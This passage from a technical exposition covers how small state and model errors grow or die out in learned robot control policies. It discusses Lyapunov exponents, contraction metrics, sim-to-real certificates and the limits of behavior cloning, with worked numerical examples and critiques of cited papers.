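Their experiments measured how smoothly return changes with the policy's parameters by varying the parameters at random and checking how quickly the spread in return shrank as the variations got smaller. For a single pendulum, it shrank at the rate expected of a smooth function. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with one motor, the estimated α was 0.43 even at γ = 0.9. The return of a one-legged hopper was nearly a straight line at γ = 0.8, began to look rough at 0.9 and was jagged at 0.99. But these policies were chosen at random, and a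 trained one might be smoother. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) shows similar landscapes in several MuJoCo tasks.

*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that choosing actions partly at random smooths out the finest spikes in the return landscape by averaging the return over many nearby possibilities. This helps explain why training works at all on such tasks.

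### Two walkers out of step

Suppose two identical walking robots start in almost the same state, and after a minute one has its left leg forward and the other its right. Their joint angles differ by about as much as they can, but both robots are upright and moving at the right speed, so they earn nearly the same reward. State divergence is a failure only if the task requires the robot to be in a particular place at a particular time, or if the divergence leads to a state the robot can't recover from.

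In several of Young and Pugeault's results, a policy's states were unstable even though its rewards were stable or high. On the simple tasks, Dreamer V3's states diverged while its rewards converged, which they measured by calculating an exponent for the sequence of rewards. In *GIFT*, SAC's policy for a walking humanoid had an exponent of 0.192, among the highest in the study, and earned 920 points out of 1,000. The policy trained with another algorithm, PPO, had an exponent of only 0.012 and earned 28 points. Its humanoid had presumably fallen over and was lying on the floor, which is a very stable state.

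On the walker and cheetah tasks, however, the reward exponents were also positive. Young and Pugeault varied the size of one small initial change to a SAC walker and found large differences in total reward, although the policy did well on average. The walker was therefore not just collecting the same rewards at different times. In a humanoid example from *GIFT*, the unstable motion eventually made the robot fall. Both papers report interquartile means, which can hide such falls because they leave out the best and worst quarters of the results.

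How much a small difference reduces reward therefore depends on how close the robot is to a boundary between success and failure. *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) maps such boundaries for a learned policy by calculating the exponent over a limited time from many starting states. Ridges in the map mark places where neighboring starts lead to different outcomes. An average exponent or average reward does not show where these places are.

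Predicting the average can also be much easier than predicting the path. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) illustrates this with the logistic map, a simple formula that turns one number into the next. Two nearby starting values soon produce unrelated sequences, but over a long run both sequences spend the same share of steps in any given range of values. A chaotic walker could likewise have a predictable average speed, but this is not guaranteed for a deterministic simulator. The paper's proof that the distribution of returns changes smoothly with the starting state requires enough randomness in the environment. Without that randomness, the proof's condition reduces to the one for single trajectories.

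Some trained policies aren't chaotic. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied policies with an internal memory that solve mazes and simple video games. After training, the memory and the environment together settled into a *limit cycle*, a repeating loop to which the system returns after a disturbance. The exponents were mostly negative, whereas those of untrained networks were positive. But these policies had an advantage over a walker, because each episode put them back at the start of the same task, which regularly erased any difference in their physical state.

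### Penalizing divergence during training

Young and Pugeault (2024) tried to reduce the exponents by changing how Dreamer V3 trains its policy. The learned model makes three random predictions of the next 15 steps from each state, and training penalizes the policy in proportion to how much the predictions differ.

| Task | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
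|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 870 | 881 |
| Cartpole balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 979 | 971 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 738 | 675 |

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but became negative only for the point mass, which is also the only task where it dropped below the threshold for a smooth return. For standing, a difference of 10⁻⁴ now takes 141 steps to reach 1, up from 55. For walking, the increase was only from 57 steps to 66. On the cartpole swing-up, the exponent rose by more than half and the reward rose by 11 percent.

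When random noise was added to every observation, the penalty raised the reward on both cartpole tasks and on walking and running, but made little difference to standing and to the cheetah. These results don't match the changes in the exponent. The swing-up policy became more robust to noise although its exponent rose, and the standing policy gained little although its exponent fell the most. One likely reason is that the exponent describes infinitesimal differences, while some of this noise was large. The penalty may also help in some way other than lowering the exponent.

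*GIFT* (global stabilisation via intrinsic fine tuning) had more success. It runs a trained policy from 128 starting states and keeps the trajectory with the highest reward. It then trains the policy further with a new reward for following that trajectory, which constrains every observed coordinate instead of just height and speed. With SAC, the exponents on six walker and humanoid tasks fell from 0.043–0.206 to 0.003–0.011, and five of the six fell below the threshold of 0.01005. The task reward hardly changed on the walker tasks and rose on the humanoid ones.

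The results were much weaker with PPO. *GIFT* describes the reduction as roughly tenfold for both algorithms, but its figures for PPO show about threefold at best. On walking, the exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053, a change well within the uncertainty. PPO's humanoid policies earned little reward to begin with, and they lost most of it on standing and walking.

### Amplification when the dynamics are wrong

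All these measurements change the state but not the physics. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh and Ravindran, 2022) provides an indirect test with inaccurate physics. Ramesh and Ravindran trained policies on learned models of seven simulated systems without contact or friction. The models were either ordinary neural networks or more accurate ones that obey the laws of mechanics.

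The exponents were negative for a reaching arm, a pendulum and a single pole on a cart, and the model's accuracy made almost no difference to the final return on these tasks. For the arm, the ordinary network's one-step error was 27 times as large as the other model's, yet the returns were 942.7 and 943.4. The exponents were positive for four systems with several links and fewer motors than joints. On three of those four, only the policy trained on the more accurate model solved the task.

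The recursion predicts this pattern, which also shows that amplification doesn't require feet hitting the floor. However, the ordinary network's one-step errors were also several times larger on the four harder systems, so the growth rate may not be the only cause.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* measured how errors grow in the simulator itself. Simulators of the ANYmal D robot trained to predict one step at a time amplified small errors at a rate of 0.61 per second, while those trained on 32 of their own steps shrank them at 1.38 per second. But the version its developers released amplified them at 0.70 per second and still made only small errors. At that rate, a tiny error grows about 130-fold in seven seconds, which may be harmless if it starts small enough.

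### Why measurements on real robots are so difficult

The definition of the exponent requires two runs that start from almost exactly the same state. *CLIFT* (2026) points out that this is impossible with a physical robot, because objects never return to exactly the same place, the lighting changes and parts wear. A difference of 10⁻⁴ is far smaller than these variations.

Comparisons between real and simulated runs show that small differences matter. *R2S-Eval* (2026) replayed the recorded joint movements of real robots in a simulator. A slight error in an object's position could change the moment of contact and turn a success into a failure, so the researchers allowed up to eight attempts with the object in slightly different poses. But a replay can't react to errors, so it is probably more fragile than a policy. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*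 (2025) ran the policy in both simulation and the real world. Because a single simulated run may correlate poorly with its real counterpart, the researchers averaged 20 simulated runs that started within a two-centimeter square around the real starting position.

Researchers studying human walking search one long recording for moments when the body was in nearly the same state, so they don't need identical starts. They then measure the distance between the movements that followed these moments and fit a line to the average logarithm of that distance. *Reliability and Minimum Detectable Change of Temporal-Spatial, Kinematic, and Dynamic Stability Measures* describes this method in detail. Its short-term exponent covers the first stride, and its long-term exponent covers the fourth to the tenth.

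*Control of Powered Ankle-Foot Prostheses on Compliant Terrain* (2025) reports short-term exponents for three people walking on a soft surface with a motorized artificial ankle. A controller designed for such terrain lowered the average exponent for forward and backward motion to 6.84, from 7.74 with the comparison controller. These figures can't be compared with those from simulated walkers, because neither controller was a learned policy and exponents from recordings also reflect ordinary variation between strides. But all the exponents were positive, which shows that people can walk with positive exponents.

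## When do errors die out instead of growing?

Errors die out when the dynamics and the policy together bring nearby states closer together at every step. The growth factor ν often doesn't reflect this, because it adds the policy's sensitivity to that of the dynamics even when the policy corrects errors.

Take a state that is a single number, such as a cart's distance from a mark on the floor. Without control, the distance grows by 20 percent per step, and the action u adds to it:

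xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ.

The policy pushes the cart back toward the mark with uₜ = −0.7xₜ, so the closed loop is xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ and every error halves at each step. The sensitivities are L_t1 = 1.2, L_t2 = 1 and L_π1 = 0.7, so the error bound grows by a factor of ν = 1.2 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.9 at each step. After 20 steps, the true error has shrunk about a millionfold, while the bound has grown about 376,000-fold.

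No bound that uses only these constants can be tighter. A faulty policy that pushes the cart away from the mark, uₜ = +0.7xₜ, has the same constants, and its errors do grow by a factor of 1.9 per step. A tighter bound has to include the direction in which the policy pushes as well as how hard it pushes.

Now suppose the floor in the test environment slopes slightly, which moves the cart an extra 0.01 at every step. The divergence follows dₜ₊₁ = 0.5dₜ + 0.01 and settles at 0.02, while the bound based on ν exceeds 4,000 by step 20.

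### Contraction and fading disturbances

A closed loop is *contracting* if any two of its trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate. That is, there are constants C and α, with α below 1, such that

‖xₜ − yₜ‖ ≤ C·αᵗ‖x₀ − y₀‖

for every pair of trajectories x and y that share the same noise. For the cart, C is 1 and α is 0.5. The Lyapunov exponent describes the average rate along a path, whereas contraction requires convergence from every pair of starting states.

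*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) calls this property incremental exponential stability. "Incremental" means that it concerns the distance between two trajectories, not their distance from a fixed target. In one example, the state x changes at the rate −x + eᵗ. Two trajectories that start 1 apart are 0.007 apart at time 5, but both are near 74 and growing fast. So contraction makes a robot's behavior insensitive to its starting state, but doesn't guarantee that the behavior is good.

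*Incremental input-to-state stability* extends the idea to trajectories that receive different disturbances. It requires that

‖xₜ − yₜ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − y₀‖, t) + σ(w),

where w is the largest difference between the disturbances at any step. The function β fades to zero as t grows, and σ is zero when the disturbances are identical. For the cart, β is 0.5ᵗ times the starting difference and σ is 2w. A single push of 0.01 still contributes 0.005 one step later, but only about 0.00001 after ten.

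One way to prove this property is to find a function V of two states that is large when the states are far apart and shrinks at each step, except for what the disturbances add. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) gives this test for discrete-time systems. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (2016) treats contraction as a special case of incremental stability, which also allows trajectories to converge more slowly than exponentially.

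Exponential convergence matters because when errors die out more slowly, a small constant push can cause a much larger lasting error. Suppose the closed loop is instead xₜ₊₁ = xₜ/(1 + |xₜ|). Errors still die out, but an error of 1 shrinks only to about 0.01 after 100 steps. A constant push of 0.0001 then produces a lasting error of about 0.01, a hundred times the push. For small pushes, the lasting error is roughly the square root of the push, so halving the push reduces the error by only about 29 percent.

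### The bound for a changed environment

A changed environment acts like a push of at most ζ at every step. If the training loop contracts with C = 1, the earlier recursion therefore holds with α in place of ν:

dₜ₊₁ ≤ α·dₜ + ζ,

and after t steps

dₜ ≤ αᵗε + ζ(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α).

The lasting error is at most ζ/(1 − α). Unlike ν, α describes the whole closed loop, so it includes the policy's corrections. With ε and ζ both 0.01, γ = 0.99 and L_r = 1, the cart loses at most about 2 in return over an unlimited horizon. Using ν = 1.9 in place of α gives no finite bound.

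As with the earlier bounds, only one of the two environments has to meet the condition, so engineers can check contraction in the simulator, where they can reset the robot to any state.

### Distances that grow before they shrink

Many stable systems don't bring states closer at every step. A difference in speed, for example, turns into a difference in position before it fades. Take a closed loop with a position p and a speed v:

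pₜ₊₁ = 0.5pₜ + 2vₜ,

vₜ₊₁ = 0.5vₜ.

Suppose two copies start at the same position with speeds that differ by 1. The table shows the ordinary distance between them, √(p² + v²), and a weighted distance that counts speed five times as heavily, √(p² + 25v²). In both formulas, p and v now stand for the differences in position and speed.

| Step | Ordinary distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
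| 1 | 2.06 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The ordinary distance doubles before it falls. A single step can multiply it by as much as 2.12, so a bound that assumes this worst case at every step would grow exponentially. Whatever the two starting states, every step shrinks the weighted distance to at most 74 percent of its previous value.

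A *contraction metric* generalizes these weights. It is a matrix M, which may vary with the state, that gives a small difference δ the squared length δᵀMδ. If this length shrinks by at least a factor of α at every step, then a theorem by Tsukamoto and colleagues implies that the ordinary distance satisfies

dₜ ≤ √(m̄/m̲)·[αᵗε + ζ(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α)].

Here m̄ and m̲ are upper and lower limits on the weight that M gives to any direction. The square root comes from converting between the two kinds of distance. In the example, the square root is 5 and the bound on the lasting error is about 19ζ. The true lasting error from a constant push is at most about 8.5ζ.

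The bounds depend on the weights. Counting speed 20 times as heavily lowers α from 0.74 to 0.55, so the bound on the starting error fades faster, but it raises the limit on the lasting error to about 45ζ. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe CV-STEM, a method that searches for a metric that gives a small limit on the lasting error. They also prove that every contracting system that changes continuously in time has a suitable metric, but finding it is difficult.

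### When the mismatch makes the loop unstable

So far the mismatch has been a push of limited size. A mismatch can also change how the loop responds to errors. Suppose that the cart's motor in the test environment is worn and delivers only 20 percent of the force the policy commands. The closed loop becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.2 × 0.7xₜ = 1.06xₜ.

An error of 0.01 now grows to 1 in about 79 steps, while in training it would have vanished. The same policy still pushes in the right direction, but too weakly to overcome the cart's tendency to move away from the mark.

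The bound for a contracting loop doesn't apply, because no fixed ζ covers this mismatch. The two environments' next states differ by 0.8 × 0.7|xₜ| = 0.56|xₜ|, which grows with the distance from the mark. If the mismatch is at most ζ plus ρ times the current divergence, then for a loop that contracts with C = 1 the recursion is

dₜ₊₁ ≤ (α + ρ)·dₜ + ζ.

If the training cart is at rest on the mark, ρ is 0.56 and α + ρ is 1.06. Errors die out only if α + ρ is below 1, which here requires the motor to deliver more than about 29 percent of the command. At 50 percent, α + ρ is 0.85, and the cart still returns to the mark, but more slowly.

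Tsukamoto and colleagues prove the corresponding result for systems that change continuously in time. A mismatch proportional to the divergence reduces the rate of contraction, and a weighted metric multiplies that reduction by √(m̄/m̲). Loops in which errors grow temporarily are therefore more fragile. In the example with position and speed, the theory guarantees that errors die out only for ρ up to about 0.05. That limit is cautious, but the true one isn't much higher. Errors stop dying out if the test environment adds 0.125 times the position to the next speed, even though each variable on its own still halves at every step.

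### Training a policy to contract

For a robot with dozens of state variables, finding a contraction metric by hand is impractical, so researchers train a neural network to produce one. Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 to do a handstand on a moving platform. They trained the policy network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used a second network to produce the matrix M for each state. During training, they added a penalty whenever the weighted distance between the robot and its target motion failed to shrink at a chosen rate.

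The metric network received information easy to obtain only in a simulator, such as the robot's exact position and velocity. The policy received only joint measurements, and it runs on the real robot without the metric network. Training with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel took about two hours.

The task was to stay within 0.8 meters of the starting point. In the paper's table of 2,500 episodes, ContractionPPO never failed, while RMA, a method that adapts the policy to its surroundings, failed 20 percent of the time and PPO alone failed 99 percent of the time. The paper's text gives failure rates of 10, 38 and 89 percent for the same methods without explaining the difference, but the ranking is the same. A version that used the ordinary distance instead of a learned metric failed every time, as one might expect if the effect of a small push during a handstand grows before it dies out.

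Zinage and colleagues also tested the real robot in winds of 4.8 to 9.6 meters per second. Training had not included such winds, but the robot stayed inside the circle and returned to a steady posture after each disturbance. A contracting loop would be expected to behave this way, but the result doesn't prove contraction, because a robot can stay within a circle even if nearby trajectories inside it separate.

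The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Theorem 1 adds up the largest possible effects of the dynamics, the policy's sensitivity and the changing metric, then subtracts the desired rate α. If the total is negative, the closed loop is supposed to contract. But the paper's own definition of contraction requires adding α. With the sign corrected, none of the terms can be negative, so the theorem never applies.

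If the state of an uncontrolled system changes at a rate equal to its own value, trajectories move apart exponentially. With a constant metric, the paper's total for this system is 2 − α, so setting the rate to α = 3 would satisfy the theorem's condition even though the trajectories diverge. Even with the right sign, the approach has the same weakness as ν, because it counts only the size of the policy's response and not its direction. The penalty used in training does depend on direction, but it checks only the states that the simulated robots visited.

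Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, raise a different objection to a method of this kind, which adds a contraction penalty to PPO without a proof that maximizing the combined objective produces a contracting policy. In their method, CARL, the metric defines the reward, so the policy gets a higher reward by keeping the weighted distance to a reference path small over the whole run.

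The CARL paper proves that the best policy for its reward makes trajectories converge, and that the convergence can be exponential with a suitable discount factor. It also describes a tradeoff between exponential convergence and the lowest total error over a long run. The proof is about the best possible policy, which training may not find. The paper reports that CARL tracked better than the comparison methods on a wheeled TurtleBot3, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged robot.

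### Contracting policies from recorded data

In *Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data*, Rezazadeh, Kia and colleagues (2021) studied how errors in a learned model affect contraction. They trained a model of the dynamics on recorded trajectories. For each recorded state, they added a second state nearby, ran the model one step from both, and trained the policy and the metric together to bring the pair closer. Another term in the training objective steered the system toward the desired final state.

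In the tests, the policies controlled a simulated drone with ten state variables, from 256 starting states. The table shows the average tracking error as the learned model gets worse. *Model predictive control* repeatedly plans ahead with the model instead of using a trained policy.

| Model's test loss | With contraction | Without contraction | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000057 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
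| 0.000082 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.000114 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.000158 | 2.9 | 5.4 | failed |
| 0.000264 | 3.6 | failed | failed |

With the best model, the three methods performed fairly similarly. As the model's loss rose nearly fivefold, the contracting policy's error rose by 87 percent, while the other two methods eventually failed to stabilize the drone. On a simulated double pendulum, the contracting policy brought the arms to rest in slightly the wrong position, which is the kind of lasting error the bound predicts when the mismatch is steady.

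Rezazadeh and colleagues also prove a condition under which the true dynamics contract if the learned ones do. The model's error must be small, and it must also change slowly from one state to the next.

Suppose the cart's true next state differs from the model's by 0.001 sin(1000x). This error never exceeds 0.001, so the real cart stays within 0.002 of the predicted trajectory once the starting error has faded. But near the mark, the error changes as fast as the state does, which raises the factor multiplying small gaps at each step from 0.5 to 1.5. Two real carts that start very close to the mark therefore move apart at first, although neither can stray far from it. If the mismatch is small, the test trajectory stays near the training trajectory. For test trajectories to converge with one another, the mismatch must also change gradually with the state, which is hard to achieve when feet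 strike the floor.

### What does a certificate from simulation prove about hardware?

A valid certificate from simulation proves that the simulated closed loop contracts within a region of states. Applying the bound to a real robot also requires a limit on the mismatch between the simulation and the robot, and a reason to believe that the robot stays in that region. Zinage and colleagues' guarantee covers only the states explored during training, and they explicitly assume that the robot never leaves them.

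Sometimes the bound itself can justify this assumption. Suppose engineers certify the cart for distances of up to 1 from the mark. If the worn motor delivers half of each command, the mismatch in this region is at most 0.35. The bound levels off at 0.35/0.5 = 0.7, so a cart that starts inside the region can't leave it. If the motor delivers 20 percent, the mismatch can reach 0.56 and the bound levels off at 1.12, which is outside the region. The certificate then can't rule out that the cart leaves the region, and in fact the cart does leave.

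The limit on the mismatch has to come from the real machine, not the simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues' TurtleBot study extended a guarantee from a simple mathematical model to a detailed simulator, but only assumed that this simulator was close to reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes the same difficulty for certificates of a policy's performance, such as its success rate. One can assume a maximum gap between simulation and reality, but the certificate then holds only if the assumption is correct, and a cautious assumption makes it looser. The alternative is to run the same trial in both, for example by moving the same box from the same starting position, and measure the gap. This works best when the simulator is wrong by a similar amount in every trial, because a constant error is easy to correct.

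*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (Maitan, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety filter on a real machine. The filter used a metric trained on a learned model of the actuator. As the machine ran, the filter changed each command by the smallest amount that would make the force error contract. When the researchers set the controller's gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to errors, to random values, the actuator became unstable without the filter but stayed stable with it. The average correction was only 0.3 percent of the maximum command.

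But the contraction condition failed at about 75 percent of time steps before the correction and at 37.5 percent afterward. (The paper describes these as steps at which the condition held, but the averages printed beside them imply the opposite.) The condition also covered only the force error, one of eight state variables. When one of the gains exceeded 100, the filter could no longer prevent instability, so Maitan and colleagues had to restrict the gains that the policy could choose. They suggest that the metric's training data contained too little noise, or that the filter, which ran 100 times per second, was too slow.

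Another approach is to make the real machine behave more like the model. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia et al., 2025) places a fast adaptive controller beneath a learned policy. The policy assumes the known model, while the lower controller counteracts model errors and outside disturbances. The policy's training doesn't change, and the method's guarantee also allows for uncertainty about the starting state. But the method assumes engineers know exactly how commands affect the machine. The unknown part of the dynamics may depend on time and the state, but not on the command, so the guarantee doesn't cover a motor that delivers only 20 percent of the commanded output.

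### Tasks that should not contract

Contraction suits tasks where the robot should end up in the same state whatever its start, such as doing a handstand or flying a drone to a target. It doesn't suit ordinary walking because, as Tsukamoto and colleagues note, a contracting system whose rules don't change with time always settles at an equilibrium, where it stops moving.

A walking policy that depends only on the current state can't contract fully and keep walking. A robot and a copy of itself one time step ahead follow the same closed loop, so under contraction the distance between them must shrink. That distance is how far the robot moves in one time step. If the distance is multiplied by α = 0.99 at each time step, and each time step lasts 0.008 seconds, the robot's movement per time step falls to about 8 percent of its original size within two seconds.

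One remedy is to give the policy a clock or a moving reference path, so that the rules change with time and all copies of the robot can converge on the same point in the stride. CARL does this by including the next part of the reference path in the policy's observations. Another remedy, transverse contraction, requires only that a disturbed robot return to its usual gait, not to the same point in it. Two robots may then stay out of step forever, like the two walkers described earlier.

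Some tasks have several good outcomes, and a policy that reaches more than one of them can't contract everywhere. Rezazadeh and colleagues cite a result that a system has at most one equilibrium in a convex region where it contracts. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its states.) Suppose a robot may park at either of two charging stations. A policy that contracted everywhere would always send it to the same station, even from right beside the other one. If the policy uses both stations, two nearly identical starting positions somewhere between them must lead to different stations.

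## Can a better learning algorithm prevent exponential growth?

A better learning algorithm cannot prevent exponential growth in every case. The bounds so far are upper limits, so they leave open whether a clever enough algorithm could always find a policy whose errors die out. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that on some tasks, no algorithm that learns only from recordings of an expert can find such a policy. On other tasks, a more complex policy or more varied recordings can prevent the growth.

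### Learning from an expert without practice

In this setting, a program receives n trajectories, each recording the states and actions of an expert, which may be a person or another controller. The program isn't given the dynamics and can't try out actions or query the expert. It must produce a policy, which then runs alone for T steps. The usual method is *behavior cloning*, which trains a network to output the expert's action in each recorded state.

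The environment is the same in the recordings and in the test, so ε and ζ are both zero. The mismatch is between the states the expert reached and those the learned policy reaches. Even so, the error spreads in the same way. Suppose the learned action differs from the expert's by at most e in the states the expert visits. This moves the next state by at most L_t2·e, so the distance between the two trajectories obeys

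dₜ₊₁ ≤ ν·dₜ + L_t2·e.

The imitation error e replaces ζ, and ν now describes the dynamics together with the learned policy. Behavior cloning can make e small, but the recordings may not show whether the learned closed loop amplifies errors. If that loop contracts, the extra cost is at most a constant times e, however long the run is. A program given the dynamics could search only among policies that make the loop contract.

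### Two systems with identical recordings

The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues rests on a pair of systems, shown here with one choice of numbers. The state has two coordinates, p and q, and the actions u and v push on them. The first system is

pₜ₊₁ = 1.25pₜ + 0.375qₜ + uₜ,

qₜ₊₁ = −0.375pₜ + 0.5qₜ + vₜ,

and the second is

pₜ₊₁ = −0.9375pₜ + 0.375qₜ + uₜ,

qₜ₊₁ = 0.5qₜ + vₜ.

Both systems are stable without any control. In the first, p on its own would grow by 25 percent per step, but it pushes q the opposite way, and q then pulls p back.

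Each system has its own expert. When p is zero, both experts choose u = −0.375q and v = 0, which cancels the effect of q on p. In both systems, p then stays at zero and q halves at every step. If every recording starts with p = 0, the two sets of recordings are identical.

The experts differ only in how they respond to a nonzero p. The first would add −1.25p to u and the second would add 0.9375p, which in each expert's own system would bring p to zero in one step. A smooth policy that copies the recordings must choose roughly u = a·p − 0.375q near zero, for some number a. Each step then multiplies p by 1.25 + a in the first system and by a − 0.9375 in the second.

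| Response to p (a) | Factor in first system | Factor in second system |
|---|---|---|
| −1.25 (first expert) | 0 | −2.19 |
| +0.9375 (second expert) | 2.19 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.25 | −0.94 |
| −0.156 (best compromise) | 1.09 | −1.09 |

Errors die out only if the factor lies between −1 and 1. That requires a < −0.25 in the first system and a > −0.0625 in the second, so no single value works for both. Even with the best compromise, p grows by 9.4 percent per step, or about 7,800-fold in 100 steps. Taking no action would be stable in both systems, but it would imitate the experts poorly, since they act when q isn't zero.

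For the error to grow, something must first move p away from zero. In the full construction, half of the episodes start in a separate region, where the expert uses a complicated smooth function of the state to bring p exactly to zero. A program that estimates this function from n recordings leaves p slightly off zero, and the closed loop amplifies that error.

The two systems also show how errors can grow when the environment changes. They behave identically along the experts' path, so a one-step mismatch measured there would be zero. But the first expert's policy, run in the second system, more than doubles any displacement in p at every step.

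### When the dynamics are stable

The first result covers "simple" policies in systems that are stable both on their own and with the expert in control. Simchowitz and colleagues call a policy simple if its action depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it, and any random noise in the action has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary network trained by behavior cloning fits this description.

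For any algorithm that produces simple policies, there is a task on which the expected extra cost is at least

C·min(1.05ᵀ·e, 1/(M·L²)).

C is a constant, L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, and M limits how quickly the policy's slope can change. The term e is the imitation error achievable with n recordings and shrinks as a power of n. In one version of the task, e is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of recordings halves it. If the error grows 5 percent per step, halving e delays the same loss by only about 14 steps.

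The theorem holds however the algorithm uses the recordings, and whether or not it is given the reward. The large errors occur with at least a fixed probability, so they don't come only from rare bad luck. But the theorem is about the worst case. It shows that each algorithm has at least one hard task, not that errors grow on most tasks.

Policies that aren't simple can escape this construction. Consider a state that is a single number x, which the dynamics multiply by either 1.05 or −1.05 at every step before adding the action. The program doesn't know which. A smooth policy that reads only the current state must amplify errors in one of the two cases, but there are several ways around this:

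- A policy with memory can work out the sign from how the state changed after its first action, and then cancel the error.
- A policy with a clock can alternate between subtracting 1.05x and adding it. One of the two is right, so the error is gone within two steps.
- A policy can choose between the two at random. Each step then either removes the error or multiplies its size by 2.1.

With random choices, an error has a 1 in 1,024 chance of remaining after ten steps, but if it does, it is about 1,670 times its original size. The average error still grows by 5 percent per step. Random choice helps because a robot can lose only so much in one episode, so a rare enormous error adds less to the average loss than a common large one. For a broad class of such policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound, in which the error stops growing at a certain level. That level falls as the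 number of recordings rises, but more slowly than the imitation error does.

### When the dynamics are unstable

If the system is stable only under the expert's control, none of these tricks works in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks on which every algorithm has an expected extra cost of at least C·min(2ᵀ·e, 1), where e is the error and T is the number of steps. This holds even if the learned policy is random, has a memory or changes abruptly with the state. With an error of 0.01, the bound reaches its maximum, C, in seven steps.

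The theorem requires a state with many coordinates, about 43 for a run of 100 steps and 61 for 1,000. The error can then point in too many directions for a policy to try the possible corrections one after another, as it could with only a few coordinates.

Unlike the program in these theorems, which can't practice, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator tries its own actions there and can find out which ones amplify errors. But that practice provides no information about how the test environment responds in states where it differs from the simulator.

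### When the recordings are spread out

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behavior cloning can prevent exponential growth under certain conditions, even if the dynamics are unstable without the expert. The expert's closed loop must contract, both policies must be smooth, and the recorded states must be spread out in every direction around the expert's usual path. The cloned policy then does worse than the expert by at most the total imitation error times a factor proportional to the horizon, plus a small term for states near the edge of the data.

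The proof uses a tube around the expert's path. Suppose the expert's feedback loop halves any deviation from the path at every step, and an action error moves the next state by at most the size of that error. If the learned action is within 0.005 of the expert's everywhere less than 0.01 from the path, the learned trajectory never leaves the tube. Recordings of the path alone can't guarantee this, because they don't show what the expert would do off the path. A good expert seldom strays, so its recordings contain even less of this information. In the two-system example, both experts keep p at zero, so the recordings never show the response that matters, which is how each expert acts when p isn't zero.

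Adding noise is a practical way to spread the data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) disturbs the expert's actions as it performs the task, but records the actions it intended. The noise moves the state furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so most of the extra data is where it helps the policy most. When half of the recordings are disturbed and half are clean, the paper's bound on the trajectory error grows only linearly with the horizon.

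On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, adding enough noise raised performance to about the level of methods that query the expert repeatedly during training. Training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance. The theorem doesn't cover HalfCheetah, because the proof assumes smooth dynamics and the robot's dynamics aren't smooth when its feet strike the floor.

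### Executing several actions at a time

Simchowitz and colleagues tested common methods on a four-dimensional version of their hard stable task. They trained each method on 8,192 recordings and ran the learned policies for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states. The expert keeps the first coordinate at zero, so they measured how far it drifted from zero under each policy.

Ordinary behavior cloning drifted badly, and its drift increased during training even as its error on held-out recordings fell. A *diffusion policy*, which generates each action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better. It improved further with *action chunking*, in which the policy plans several actions and executes them all before reading the state again. With chunking, the error didn't grow exponentially.

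Purely random actions eventually beat every learned policy. They caused larger errors at first, but they didn't depend on the state, so those errors never affected later actions. This was a single task designed to be hard, so it shows that the effect exists but can't tell us how common it is.

The two-system example shows why chunking helps. Suppose a program has mistaken the first system for the second. If it acts one step at a time, it multiplies p by 2.19 at every step. If it instead plans 24 actions and executes them all, only the first does any harm, because in the plan p is zero from then on. At first p grows about threefold, but the stable dynamics then shrink it, and by the end of the chunk it is 7 percent smaller than at the start. With chunks of 32 actions, p shrinks by 58 percent per chunk.

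Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if the dynamics are stable on their own and the chunks are long enough, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the imitation error, whatever the horizon. The policy has to execute the whole chunk, since planning many actions and executing only the first doesn't help. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm that hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, while the number of actions planned mattered much less.

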